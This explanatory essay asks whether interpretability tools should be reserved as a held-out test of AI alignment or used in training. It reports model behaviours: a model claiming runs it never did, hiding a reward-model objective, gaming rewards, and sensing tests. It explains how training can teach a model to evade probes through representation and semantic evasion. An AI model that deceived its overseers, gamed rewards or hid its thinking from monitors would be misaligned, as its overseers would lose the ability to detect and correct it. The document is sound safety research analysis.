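# Interpretability as a held-out safety test, and the risks of training on it

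## What it means to reserve interpretability as a test

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. It matters for safety because a developer who judges a language model only by its answers cannot tell an honest model from one that gives honest-looking answers while somebody is checking. Tools that analyze the computation behind the answers might reveal the difference. Many researchers therefore hope to examine each finished model with such tools and hold back any model in which they find deception or another unwanted trait.

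Developers could also use interpretability readings in training to remove whatever traits the tools detect. But a model can learn to pass the scan while keeping the trait, and a clean scan is then little evidence that the trait is gone. Some researchers conclude that interpretability should stay out of training altogether, while others think this gives up too much. Who is right depends largely on what the tools measure and how training changes a model.

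### What the tools read

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes its list, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations and weights together are the model's internals, as opposed to the text it produces.

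The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier for one property. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects examples, labels each one honest or deceptive, runs the model on them, and fits a formula that separates the two groups by their activations at some layer. The formula is often just a weighted sum of those activations.

An invented example shows the arithmetic, with three activations where a real model has thousands. A sales chatbot writes "This car has never been in an accident", although the service record in its prompt lists a collision. Say that the activations at the end of the sentence are (1.5, 0.2, 0.8) and that the probe computes

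$$s = 2a_1 - a_2 + 0.5a_3 - 1$$

The score is 3.0 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.2, which the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, converts to a 0.90 probability of deception. If the service record were clean, the chatbot might write exactly the same sentence, and a reader who saw only that sentence couldn't tell the two cases apart. But the activations might then be (0.3, 1.1, 0.4), which would give a probability of 0.21.

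Probes take almost no extra compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations they read (*AI Safety at the Frontier*, 2026). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of probes. A probe finds only concepts that somebody has already thought of and labelled. It also detects only a correlation, so the model may not use the pattern that the probe reads.

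Sparse autoencoders start without a list of concepts. Models seem to represent far more concepts than they have activations in a layer, by spreading each concept over many numbers and using each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that tries to separate the concepts again. It expands the activations into a much larger set of components, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from the few that remain. Ideally each component stands for one concept, which researchers name by looking at the texts that activate it. Some information is lost in the rebuilding. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million components, and it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.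 The components also depend on the autoencoder's training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good component for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat had one.

An activation oracle gives its reading in words. It is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take an activation vector $v$ from the model under study and add it, suitably rescaled, to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder in the prompt:

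$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

An ordinary question, such as whether a film review is positive, appears next to the placeholder. The oracles were trained on about a million examples of fairly mundane tasks, including yes-or-no classification, questions about a model's instructions, and guessing the words just before or after the activations. They could also do tasks they had not been trained on. One test used twenty models that had been given extra training to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals.

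Fluent answers can be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the faults of current oracles. The paper also notes that an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. When this happens, a correct answer is no evidence that the oracle has read anything beyond what the text states. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found similar errors in a related tool, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy of a model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, so that training can reward descriptions that carry real information. The descriptions still sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the transcript.

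All of these tools can serve as detectors, meaning tools that score a model for unwanted behaviour or thinking. (A detector may also read only text.)

### What a training signal does

Training changes a model's weights so as to improve a number. In gradient descent the number is a loss, which measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it:

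$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure repeats this step many times and does not distinguish between good and bad reasons for a fall in the loss.

Suppose a developer adds the deception probe's score to the loss. The most direct way to lower the score is to move the activations in the direction opposite to the probe's weights, which for the sales chatbot means lowering the first activation, raising the second and lowering the third. If training moves the activations from (1.5, 0.2, 0.8) to (−0.1, 1.0, 0.4), the score drops from 2.2 to −2.0 and the probability of deception from 0.90 to 0.12. The chatbot may now admit to the collision, or it may write the same false sentence as before with activations that the probe misclassifies. The loss is equally low either way. Obfuscation is a change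 after which the unwanted behaviour persists but the detector no longer shows it.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a scoring rule gives each whole answer a reward, and the update makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. No gradient has to pass through the scoring rule, so a detector can supply the reward without training pushing directly on the activations it reads. The model can still drift towards evasion, as Steven Byrnes explains in a footnote to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Suppose that a system has one deceptive plan that sets off a probe and another that does not, and that setting off the probe lowers the reward. If the system ever happens to try the second plan, that plan gets more reward and becomes more frequent. A plan that only partly avoids detection can also get enough reward to lead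 the system there in stages.

A related problem in machine learning is that a model may do well only on the examples it was trained on. Developers have long guarded against this by splitting their data into three parts. They compute the loss on the training set and use it to update the weights. They leave the validation set out of the loss, but use it to compare versions of the model and choose settings. They use the test set last, to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new cases.

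A validation set used to choose a model can't also reliably measure how well that model performs, because choosing is a mild form of training. If twenty versions of a classifier are each really right 80% of the time, the one that does best on a hundred validation examples will score around 87% by luck alone, but only about 80% on fresh examples. A held-out test avoids this because its results play no part in training or choosing the model.

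### Interpretability as the test set

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied this scheme to AI safety in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Talking to the model cannot settle whether it has these faults, because it might lie. He compares relying on its answers to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may be informative but is unreliable.

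In a footnote, Amodei treats the usual methods of shaping a model's behaviour as the training set. These include reinforcement learning from human ratings, training on a written constitution, and techniques that help people supervise work too hard for them to check unaided. Interpretability is the test set, an independent check uncontaminated by training. Amodei therefore argues that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on interpretability outputs, because doing so destroys that independence. They should also avoid consulting the outputs too often during one production run to decide what to change, since each consultation leaks a little information about the test into training, though much more slowly than direct training does.

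The footnote is attached to a sentence that suggests the opposite approach. In the main text, Amodei compares interpretability to a doctor's use of MRI, in which the doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see how the treatment is going. A doctor can repeat this as often as necessary because a tumour does not adapt to the scanner. A developer who keeps scanning and retraining a model until the scan is clean is using interpretability as a validation set, and the final scan is clean partly because the developer searched for a clean result. The footnote does not specify how many scans are too many. It also applies only to official, high-stakes production models, so it leaves room for laboratory experiments that train on interpretability.

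Anthropic's practice since then shows how easily testing and training uses of interpretability mix. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders as a test when it audited Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 before their release. In one test of whether a model takes destructive actions while writing code, the autoencoders' descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never voiced the suspicion. But the same tool also helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages. Fixing such data is an obvious step, but it changes training because of an interpretability reading, which is the gradual leak of test information into training that Amodei's footnote warns of.

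### Where the warning came from

The ideas of auditing models with interpretability and training on it developed together. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger gave his interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. The first benefit Hubinger listed was a "mulligan", or second chance. Developers could inspect a model before deployment and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. This works as long as the model is not actively deceiving the tools. A later item on the list was feedback on the model's process as well as its output, much as teachers ask students to show their work. Olah and coauthors had already written that such feedback might end with the model fooling its overseers.

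Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this second caution into a general principle in 2022. Item 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, holds that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. In Yudkowsky's words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The logic is hard to fault, since both effects lower the detector's score, but the item doesn't estimate how large each effect is. Training on a detector could be worthwhile if nearly all the optimisation went into better thoughts, but it would be disastrous if nearly all of it went into concealment. Experiments are needed to find out which happens and under what conditions.

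Later that year the interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey looked at the danger in more detail. Sharkey (2022), in *Circumventing interpretability*, distinguishes active evasion, which a model carries out through its own actions, from passive evasion, which arises in the ordinary course of learning. Passive evasion worried Sharkey more. It requires no cunning: a penalty on the unsafe thoughts that a tool can see tends to push such thoughts into the tool's blind spots, whether or not the model has any notion that the tool exists. (A model clever enough for the active kind, Sharkey reasoned, would probably have better ways to escape control.)

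Sharkey thought that including interpretability in the loss might still be worthwhile in two cases. In the first, the tools cover every detail of the model's representations, so nothing is hidden. That is a long way off. Amodei wrote that over 30 million concepts had been found in one mid-sized commercial model, and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion. In the second, a model could get around the penalty, but the penalty makes dangerous thinking so awkward that it helps on balance. Sharkey did not know whether this was true, and thought it dangerous to stake survival on it.

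Sharkey's preferred alternative was to use interpretability as a "validation set" and start over when it reveals something dangerous. A loss term corrects the model at every training step, whereas a discarded model provides little information beyond the fact that it failed, so there is far less feedback from which evasion could develop. Still, a team that keeps training new models until one passes is selecting for passing. If it learns nothing from the failures, it can end up with a model that passes only because its problems fall in the tools' blind spots. The procedure is also expensive, and Sharkey foresaw that the leaders of an AI project might resist discarding a model that had taken millions of dollars and weeks to train.

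Sharkey suggested an early-warning test for projects that train with interpretability tools anyway. Developers would penalise the model for any readable trace of a harmless fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, while still giving it tasks that need the fact. If the model still succeeds, it must be holding the knowledge in a form that the tools cannot read.

### The rule to train on outputs only

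In March 2025 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a prohibition. He was responding to an OpenAI study in which training against bad reasoning in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, had taught the model to hide its intentions. *The Most Forbidden Technique* describes a model that produces an output X by some method M, which people analyse with a technique T to learn what the model is up to. Under Mowshowitz's rule, developers may train on X but never on M or T.

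In the sales chatbot example, X is the sentence about the car, M is the computation that produced it, and T is the probe. When a customer catches the lie and the chatbot loses reward for it, training acts on X. This changes M, but the chatbot may become more honest or may only learn to tell lies that customers don't catch. The probe still has a chance of showing which happened, because training hasn't favoured activations that look innocent to it. Once the probe's score enters the reward, that chance shrinks, because training then rewards innocent-looking activations whether or not the chatbot is honest. The ban on training on M follows from the ban on training on T, because grading M requires some technique for analysing it.

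Taken literally, the rule is very strict. Zvi counts indirect pressure as well, so any use of a monitor's findings that affects this model or another one applies some optimisation against the monitor, even without gradient training. On that reading, a developer who scraps a model after a bad scan has also applied some of this pressure. But a test that can never change a decision is useless, and in the rule's own wording the pressure available from T is precious and should be used wisely, which implies limiting its use rather than forbidding it. In practice, then, the rule is close to Amodei's footnote, with a complete ban on direct training and limits on every other use.

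Even if developers never trained on interpretability, its readings would not be guaranteed to be trustworthy. Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, said of the OpenAI result that a sufficiently smart deceptive model could leave its deception out of its chain of thought without any training on the chain.

Byrnes, who calls the forbidden practice "interpretability-in-the-loop training", fully accepts the argument against it for straightforward training of language models, but proposes an exception based on the human brain. People feel rewarded or pained by what they believe about a friend far away, so something in the brain must detect beliefs and turn them into reward. But that reward adjusts what people want, while a separate process adjusts what they believe, so the reward does not directly corrupt the beliefs that trigger it. Language models lack this separation. The example matters mainly because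 it shows that the objection is to a particular loop, in which the training signal can rewrite the same internals that the detector reads. A method that broke the loop would have to be judged separately.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, says it is working on methods of roughly this sort. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, proposes using interpretability to steer what a model learns from each piece of data. The essay acknowledges that this is in real tension with Amodei's proposal, and suggests dividing the tools. Developers would train with tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and reserve slower, more expressive ones, such as activation oracles, for testing the finished model. Goodfire describes this division as hypothetical so far, and says it would need extensive testing before any developer used it in training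 a leading model. The essay also warns that all interpretability tools may have to rely on some of the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which would limit how independent one tool can be of another. Whether interpretability can be used both to train a model and to test it depends on how much the two sets of tools have in common, and on whether training with one set makes the model harder to read with the other.

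## Working out how much a reserved test can prove

No test of a model is perfect, so a pass only changes the odds that the model is safe. The size of the change depends on how often the test passes safe models and how often it passes unsafe ones. The final odds also depend on what share of the models were safe to begin with. Alignment researchers have debated a small numerical example of this, which shows what a developer stands to lose by training on the test.

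### Discarding failures versus training on the test

Suppose a company has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that has the aims its developers intended. An idea picked at random has a 10% chance of working. The company also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But for any misaligned model that fails the test, a slight change to the weights would produce a misaligned model that passes.

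Say that the company leaves the test until the end of training. If the model fails, the company throws it away and trains a new one with another idea from the list. Out of every 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, and 9 of those pass too. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds, with $A$ for aligned, $M$ for misaligned and $T$ for passing the test:

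$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(M\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid M)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(M)}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1$$

The ratio $P(T\mid A)/P(T\mid M)$, here 9, measures how strongly a pass supports $A$ over $M$. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the company has to train about 5.6 on average to get one that passes.

Now say that the company adds a penalty for failing the test to the loss instead. The 90 bad ideas still tend to produce misaligned models, but for each of them a slight change to the weights removes the penalty, and gradient descent is very good at finding such changes. Nearly all 100 models pass, 10 of them are aligned, and a pass means 10%, which is what the company would have had with no test at all. (This figure is less certain than the 50%, which follows strictly from the assumptions. The penalty might push a few models towards alignment, and nobody can work out from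 the set-up alone how many.)

Discarding models that fail the test and training on the test both favour models that pass, but discarding a model doesn't alter it. The 9 misaligned models that pass do so by luck, and discarding the others doesn't make a misaligned model more likely to pass. Training on the test does, because each step of gradient descent pushes the model towards a pass. Similarly, an employer who gives each applicant an unexpected French sentence to translate will mostly hire people who speak French, but if the job advertisement includes the sentence, applicants will memorise the translation.

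### Changing the assumptions

Nobody knows the true figures for any test of alignment, so the sums that follow are illustrations and not estimates.

Training on a test, or on something similar to it, might damage the test without ruining it. Suppose the share of misaligned models that pass rises from 10% to 60% and everything else stays the same. The ratio falls from 9 to 1.5, the odds become 1 to 6, and a model that passes has a 14% chance of being aligned. But the company would see 63 models in 100 pass instead of 18, and without a separate way to check the test, it might well mistake this for progress.

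A second test could repair the damage, or improve on the original 50%, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a company uses two undamaged tests, each with the 90% figures above. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply, the odds become 9 to 1, and a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. The company then has to train about 11 models on average to get one that passes both. If the tests err on exactly the same models, the second adds nothing and the figure stays at 50%. In an intermediate case, the second test still passes 90% of the aligned models that passed the first, but catches only half of the misaligned ones that got through. A model that passes both then has about a 64% chance of being aligned. Adding tests therefore helps much less than it seems to if they share blind spots, and researchers have to measure how often real detectors fail together.

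The original example also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic. The same community came up with all of them and would try them on similar networks with similar data, so if one fails for a deep reason, the others may fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy and 20% of the ideas work, and a 50% chance that none of them do. On average, 10% of the ideas still work. If alignment is fairly easy, a model that passes the test has a 69% chance of being aligned. If none of the ideas work, the company still eventually gets a pass, because one misaligned model in ten passes, but the model it gets is misaligned. A company that retries until something passes therefore ends up with an aligned model about 35% of the time.

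In this version, the number of failures also matters. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If the first nine fail and the tenth passes, the chance is only about 21%, because nine failures in a row suggest that none of the ideas work. A company that reports only the final pass therefore leaves out much of the evidence.

### Objections to the example

The arithmetic is correct, but if aligned models are very rare, a model that passes is probably still misaligned. If 1% of ideas work, a model that passes the same 90% test has only an 8% chance of being aligned. If aligned models are also only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance is 2%. Someone who thinks alignment is that hard, or tests are that bad, can accept the argument for reserving the test and still expect the approach to fail.

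Developers also adjust the recipe after each result instead of choosing their next attempt at random, and they usually try for the highest score they can get, so the test becomes a validation set. If a failing misaligned model is always close to a passing one, as the argument against gradient descent assumes, then a company that tweaks its recipe slightly after each failure could also end up with a misaligned model that passes. Machine learning practice is mildly reassuring, since overfitting to a validation set is usually far less severe than overfitting to training data. But a validation set for an image classifier contains thousands of labelled pictures, and no comparable set exists for alignment.

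Cost, which already worried Sharkey, also limits the number of attempts. If a company in the original example can afford only three attempts, there is a 55% chance that all of them fail. In that case, it must stop, find more money, or release a model that failed.

Some critics go further and deny that there is a sharp line between training losses and validation losses. They argue that almost everything in ordinary training has some correlation with alignment, so a developer who keeps one more measure out of the loss is still training on others that correlate with it. For them, what matters is the final odds that a model that passes the test is aligned. By Bayes' rule, these odds depend on the base rate of aligned models as well as on the quality of the test. Training on the test can therefore improve the odds even if it makes the test less reliable, provided it produces enough additional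 aligned models.

With the damaged test above, which has a ratio of 1.5, 40% of the company's models must be aligned for a model that passes to have a 50% chance of being aligned, as it did before the damage. Training on the test would therefore have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to 40% just to break even on safety, although the company would then need an average of only 1.4 attempts instead of 5.6. If training made the test completely uninformative, the break-even share would be 50%.

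The critics suggest that a gain of that size might be plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake a pass and its values are still forming. A push towards good behaviour at that stage might last even if the finished model could easily fake the same test. The critics also think that retrying until something passes is a poor use of a good test, and that it would be better to run the test on cheap throwaway models to find bad training ideas and drop them.

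The mathematics in this reply is correct, and it refutes the claim that reserving a test is always best. But it doesn't show that training on the test ever raises the base rate by enough, which would take experiments to establish. Training on the test also carries a worse risk, because a developer who is wrong about the gain ends up with a bad model and a test that passes it. If the developer reserves the test and the base rate turns out to be low, the test still works.

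### A blind audit of a model with a hidden aim

All of this assumes a test that can tell aligned from misaligned models fairly well, and it is not obvious that interpretability provides one. Researchers can't measure its error rates on naturally misaligned models because they have no collection of known examples. Instead, they use model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw.

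Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a trial of this kind. It involved reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human raters and score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. One group of researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that includes chocolate, even one for an omelette. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make all 52 errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Its belief that reward models make these errors was the only link between the five and the 47, so the researchers could be confident that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

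Four teams that didn't know how the model had been made then investigated it. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to errors in reward models and list those errors. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the tiny part of the data that described the errors. They could then read the list there or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

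The best team used a sparse autoencoder and needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active components until they found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. Anthropic then fed the same sentence to a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the incriminating documents equally well. The sentence and the documents were both about AI systems misbehaving, so finding the documents didn't require extracting hidden knowledge from the model, which is what the researcher had at first seemed to do.

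The omelette gave the autoencoder a fairer chance to prove itself. A search for documents similar to the chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes. Among the components active while the model writes the recipe, however, are some for reward-model errors, and by switching these on and off the researchers established that they cause the model to add the chocolate. That is a real advantage over searching the data. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that the work doesn't yet show whether interpretability helps in practice, and warned against reading much into the ranking of four teams. (The teams also differed in how much access they had to the model itself.)

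The audit gives some idea of how often auditors catch a flawed model, but the calculation also depends on how often they would wrongly flag a sound one. The audit couldn't measure that, because every team investigated the same flawed model and knew that something was wrong with it. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

Newer tools may depend less on the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the tool that describes activations in words and had them investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools and could succeed even without the model's training data, whereas the fourth human team had failed without it. But researchers had put this flaw there, and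 flaws that arise by accident may look different inside the model.

### How developers use internals now

Anthropic publishes a long report, called a system card, with each new model. These reports show that interpretability has a smaller place in actual release decisions than Amodei's "brain scan" would suggest. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, most of the alignment assessment concerns behaviour. The main automated audit ran about 4,100 investigations of the model's conduct. The analysis of internals takes up a few pages in a part of the card about whether the rest of the assessment is reliable.

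For that analysis, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder and a set of transcripts, and asked it to find places where the model's internals differed from what the model wrote or did. In one coding session, the model could not run code but told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The autoencoder's readings at those words described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In another session, the model talked for many simulated months to a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well. The readings described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody in it had mentioned grading.

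Other readings suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it began to reason about whether to take it, or had treated something as approved when the user hadn't approved it. In other cases, the model thought a scenario was a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic judged that none of this pointed to significant misalignment and that it matched what earlier models had done.

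The coding case is a good example of what internals can add. Anybody could tell from the transcript that the claim was false, since the model had no way to run anything. The reading is evidence that the model represented it as false, which makes it more like a lie than a mistake. The emotional-support case is harder to judge, because these tools sometimes make things up and there was less to check the reading against. (Much later in the conversation, the model did briefly wonder in its written reasoning whether the whole thing was a roleplay or a test.)

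Neither case is a reserved test of the kind the calculation assumes. The investigator looked only at transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. A reserved test is supposed to catch a model that hides its aims well enough to raise no flags, but such a model would never have reached this stage. All the activations also came from an early snapshot of the model, not the version Anthropic released, and Anthropic does not describe any result that would have counted as a failure.

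Some other uses come closer. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale across transcripts from reinforcement learning, a much broader sample than a set of flagged conversations. But if developers change the training because of what such monitoring finds, they are using it as a validation set. In another 2026 audit, Anthropic suppressed a model's internal representations of being tested, and the model became more deceptive, by a larger margin than its recent predecessors had. Here the tool makes the behavioural test harder for the model to recognise, but the verdict still comes from the model's behaviour.

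Behavioural tests increasingly need support from other evidence. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, than in those of any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict. In response, it uses interpretability, along with monitoring during training, internal transcripts and outside testers.

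The overall case for safety has the same structure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment running through all their behaviour, and it supports this with four weaker claims. One cites experience with earlier models, two concern the training process, and only the fourth appeals to the alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". As with the second test, several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, to the extent that they don't all fail together. A model that could tell when it was being tested might undermine more than one of them at once, and the report's limitations include the possibility that such awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

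For each new model, Anthropic argues mainly from what has changed since the last one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which discusses the latest card, Mowshowitz likes this format but fears that it will keep old arguments in use after they stop being credible, because each change is small enough to dismiss. Anthropic considered two of its supporting claims weaker for Mythos 5.2 because the model is more capable, and one of them was the claim that rests on the alignment assessment. Anthropic still kept its conclusion, arguing that it had more support than it needed, and Mowshowitz agreed for now.

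### Doubts about relying on internals

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but has changed his mind. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that the usual case for interpretability, that an AI can fake what it says much more easily than what it thinks, holds it to a lower standard than behavioural testing. Interpretability tools also make errors, and researchers have no ground truth about a model's thoughts to check them against. The worst problem for a safety test is showing that a model is not deceptive. A probe that fires is some evidence of deception, but one that doesn't fire may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to rule deception out.

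Commenters on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* discussed this last point. One suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where something might be hiding. Another replied that no explanation so far accounts for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model it covers. Nanda added that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can contain a good deal that nobody has understood, for instance in the exact values of its components. A more hopeful commenter thought a full inventory was unnecessary, since developers mainly need to know whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. That question is much easier, but it assumes that deception leaves traces the tools can detect.

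The practical record is mixed too. *The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's guide to the field's techniques, reports that sparse autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods at jobs such as lie detection. In July 2025, Nanda told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, was probably dead.

Nanda concludes that interpretability belongs in a portfolio of imperfect defences, where it can add a signal whose errors differ from those of behavioural tests. The calculation supports this, but also shows how far such a portfolio is from high reliability, which Nanda tentatively puts at about 99.9%. With the original example's figures, a company would need five tests with fully independent errors to be that sure of a model, and these would be very hard to find if they all read the same activations.

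Even an accurate reading may not persuade a company to act. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research imagines a well-supported tool reporting that an AI's action was deliberate and would have terrible consequences, but people can't see how the action would cause them, even after an explanation. Redwood doubts that this would move a company to take expensive steps such as withdrawing the model. A suspicious pattern on a deception probe would be no more persuasive. To trigger a strong response, the evidence must at some point rest on behaviour that many people can recognise as bad.

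If that is right, it weakens a reserved test however good the tool is. Suppose the company in the original example overrules half of the failures because they rest on internals alone. Then 55% of misaligned models get through, along with 95% of aligned ones, and a released model has only a 16% chance of being aligned. Overruling those failures would do nearly as much damage as training on the test did when it raised the pass rate to 60%.

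One possible remedy, which Redwood Research mentions, is for companies to commit to a response before anybody knows which model will fail, perhaps in a legally binding contract. Another is to use the model's internals to search for an input that makes it do something plainly terrible, and then show people the behaviour. This search needs restraint, because enough effort can probably make any model look misaligned. In the omelette experiment, a small and harmless case of this approach, the researchers traced a suspicious component to an effect on the recipe that anybody could see.

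Redwood also sees a use for detectors that convince only specialists. Researchers could test which ways of removing misalignment the detector responds to, or even train against it. A more robust detector would be more useful for both. But training against a detector is safe only if a model can pass it more easily by becoming aligned than by fooling it, and the worked example assumes that fooling it is easier.

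## How training on a detector weakens it, and when it produces honesty instead

When training penalises a model for a bad detector score, the model may drop the unwanted behaviour, or it may keep the behaviour and hide it from the detector (obfuscation). Obfuscation takes two forms, which need different remedies.

### Two ways to evade a probe

Take the sales chatbot that lies about a car's accident record, and suppose that its activations at the end of a sentence are just two numbers, so that each sentence is a point on a sheet of graph paper. Before training, its lies cluster around (3, 1) and its honest statements around (1, 1). A simple probe that separates them is

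$$s = a_1 - 2$$

which flags every sentence to the right of the vertical line $a_1 = 2$. The probe's direction is horizontal, so moving a point up or down makes no difference to its score.

In representation evasion, the chatbot keeps telling the same lies, but its activations shift so that the probe misclassifies them. The clusters of lies and honest statements might both slide two units to the left, which puts the lies where the honest statements used to be. Or the difference between the clusters might rotate until it is vertical, which the probe doesn't detect. In semantic evasion, the chatbot moves to outputs that the probe already misclassified before training. For example, the probe may never have worked well on vague reassurances, such as "This car has a great safety record". If training penalises flat denials of the collision, the chatbot may start to mislead customers with these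 reassurances instead.

| | Lies | Honest statements | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | Catches the lies | Not needed |
| Activations slide left | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | Misses the lies | Works, with the line at $a_1 = 0$ |
| Difference rotates | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | Misses the lies | Works, with the line at $a_2 = 2$ |
| Chatbot turns to vague lies | (1.5, 2) | (1, 1) | Misses the lies | Works only if somebody labels the new lies |

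After a slide or a rotation, the information is still there, and a researcher can recover it by running the old labelled examples through the changed model and fitting a new probe. If training mixes the two clusters so that no straight line separates them, a linear probe fails even after refitting, though a more flexible classifier might succeed. Refitting is also difficult after semantic evasion, because the old examples contain few lies of the new kind, and somebody has to notice that the new sentences are lies before anyone can label them.

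A developer can rule out representation evasion by having an unchanged copy of the model read the chatbot's text and running the probe on that copy, since training doesn't update the copy and so can't shift its activations. But this method doesn't protect against semantic evasion, and it can't reveal a thought that exists only in the trained model and leaves no trace in the text.

Earlier work on attacks had shown that people who try to fool probes often succeed. The question here is how often training also fools them when the developer is trying to avoid that.

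A probe can weaken even when the model isn't trained against it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), researchers trained a model on a coding reward and tracked a probe that played no part in the training. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model changed. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. A drop in a frozen probe's score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned to evade the probe.

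### How hard training pushes on the probe

The strongest pressure comes from adding the probe's score to the loss and passing gradients through the probe, which gives training the exact direction in which to move the activations. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"*, the LessWrong user williawa expects this to fail because reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) is probably a complicated behaviour that depends on much of the network, while a linear probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent can easily rotate one representation a little, but it takes much longer to rebuild large circuits.

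A gentler option is to use the probe's score only as a reward, as Goodfire does with probes for hallucination. williawa is more hopeful about this approach, because reinforcement learning selects among things the model already does. If a model attempts a task 32 times and cheats in 16 of them, a probe that catches 95% of cheats will miss 0.8 on average. About 95% of the unpenalized attempts are then honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty.

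That is a good argument about the first few updates, but a long training run leaves time for the drift towards evasion that Byrnes described, provided that the cheats the probe misses earn more than honest attempts and have something in common that the model can learn to repeat. (williawa concedes that the argument probably fails against a superintelligence that deliberately tries to subvert the probe.)

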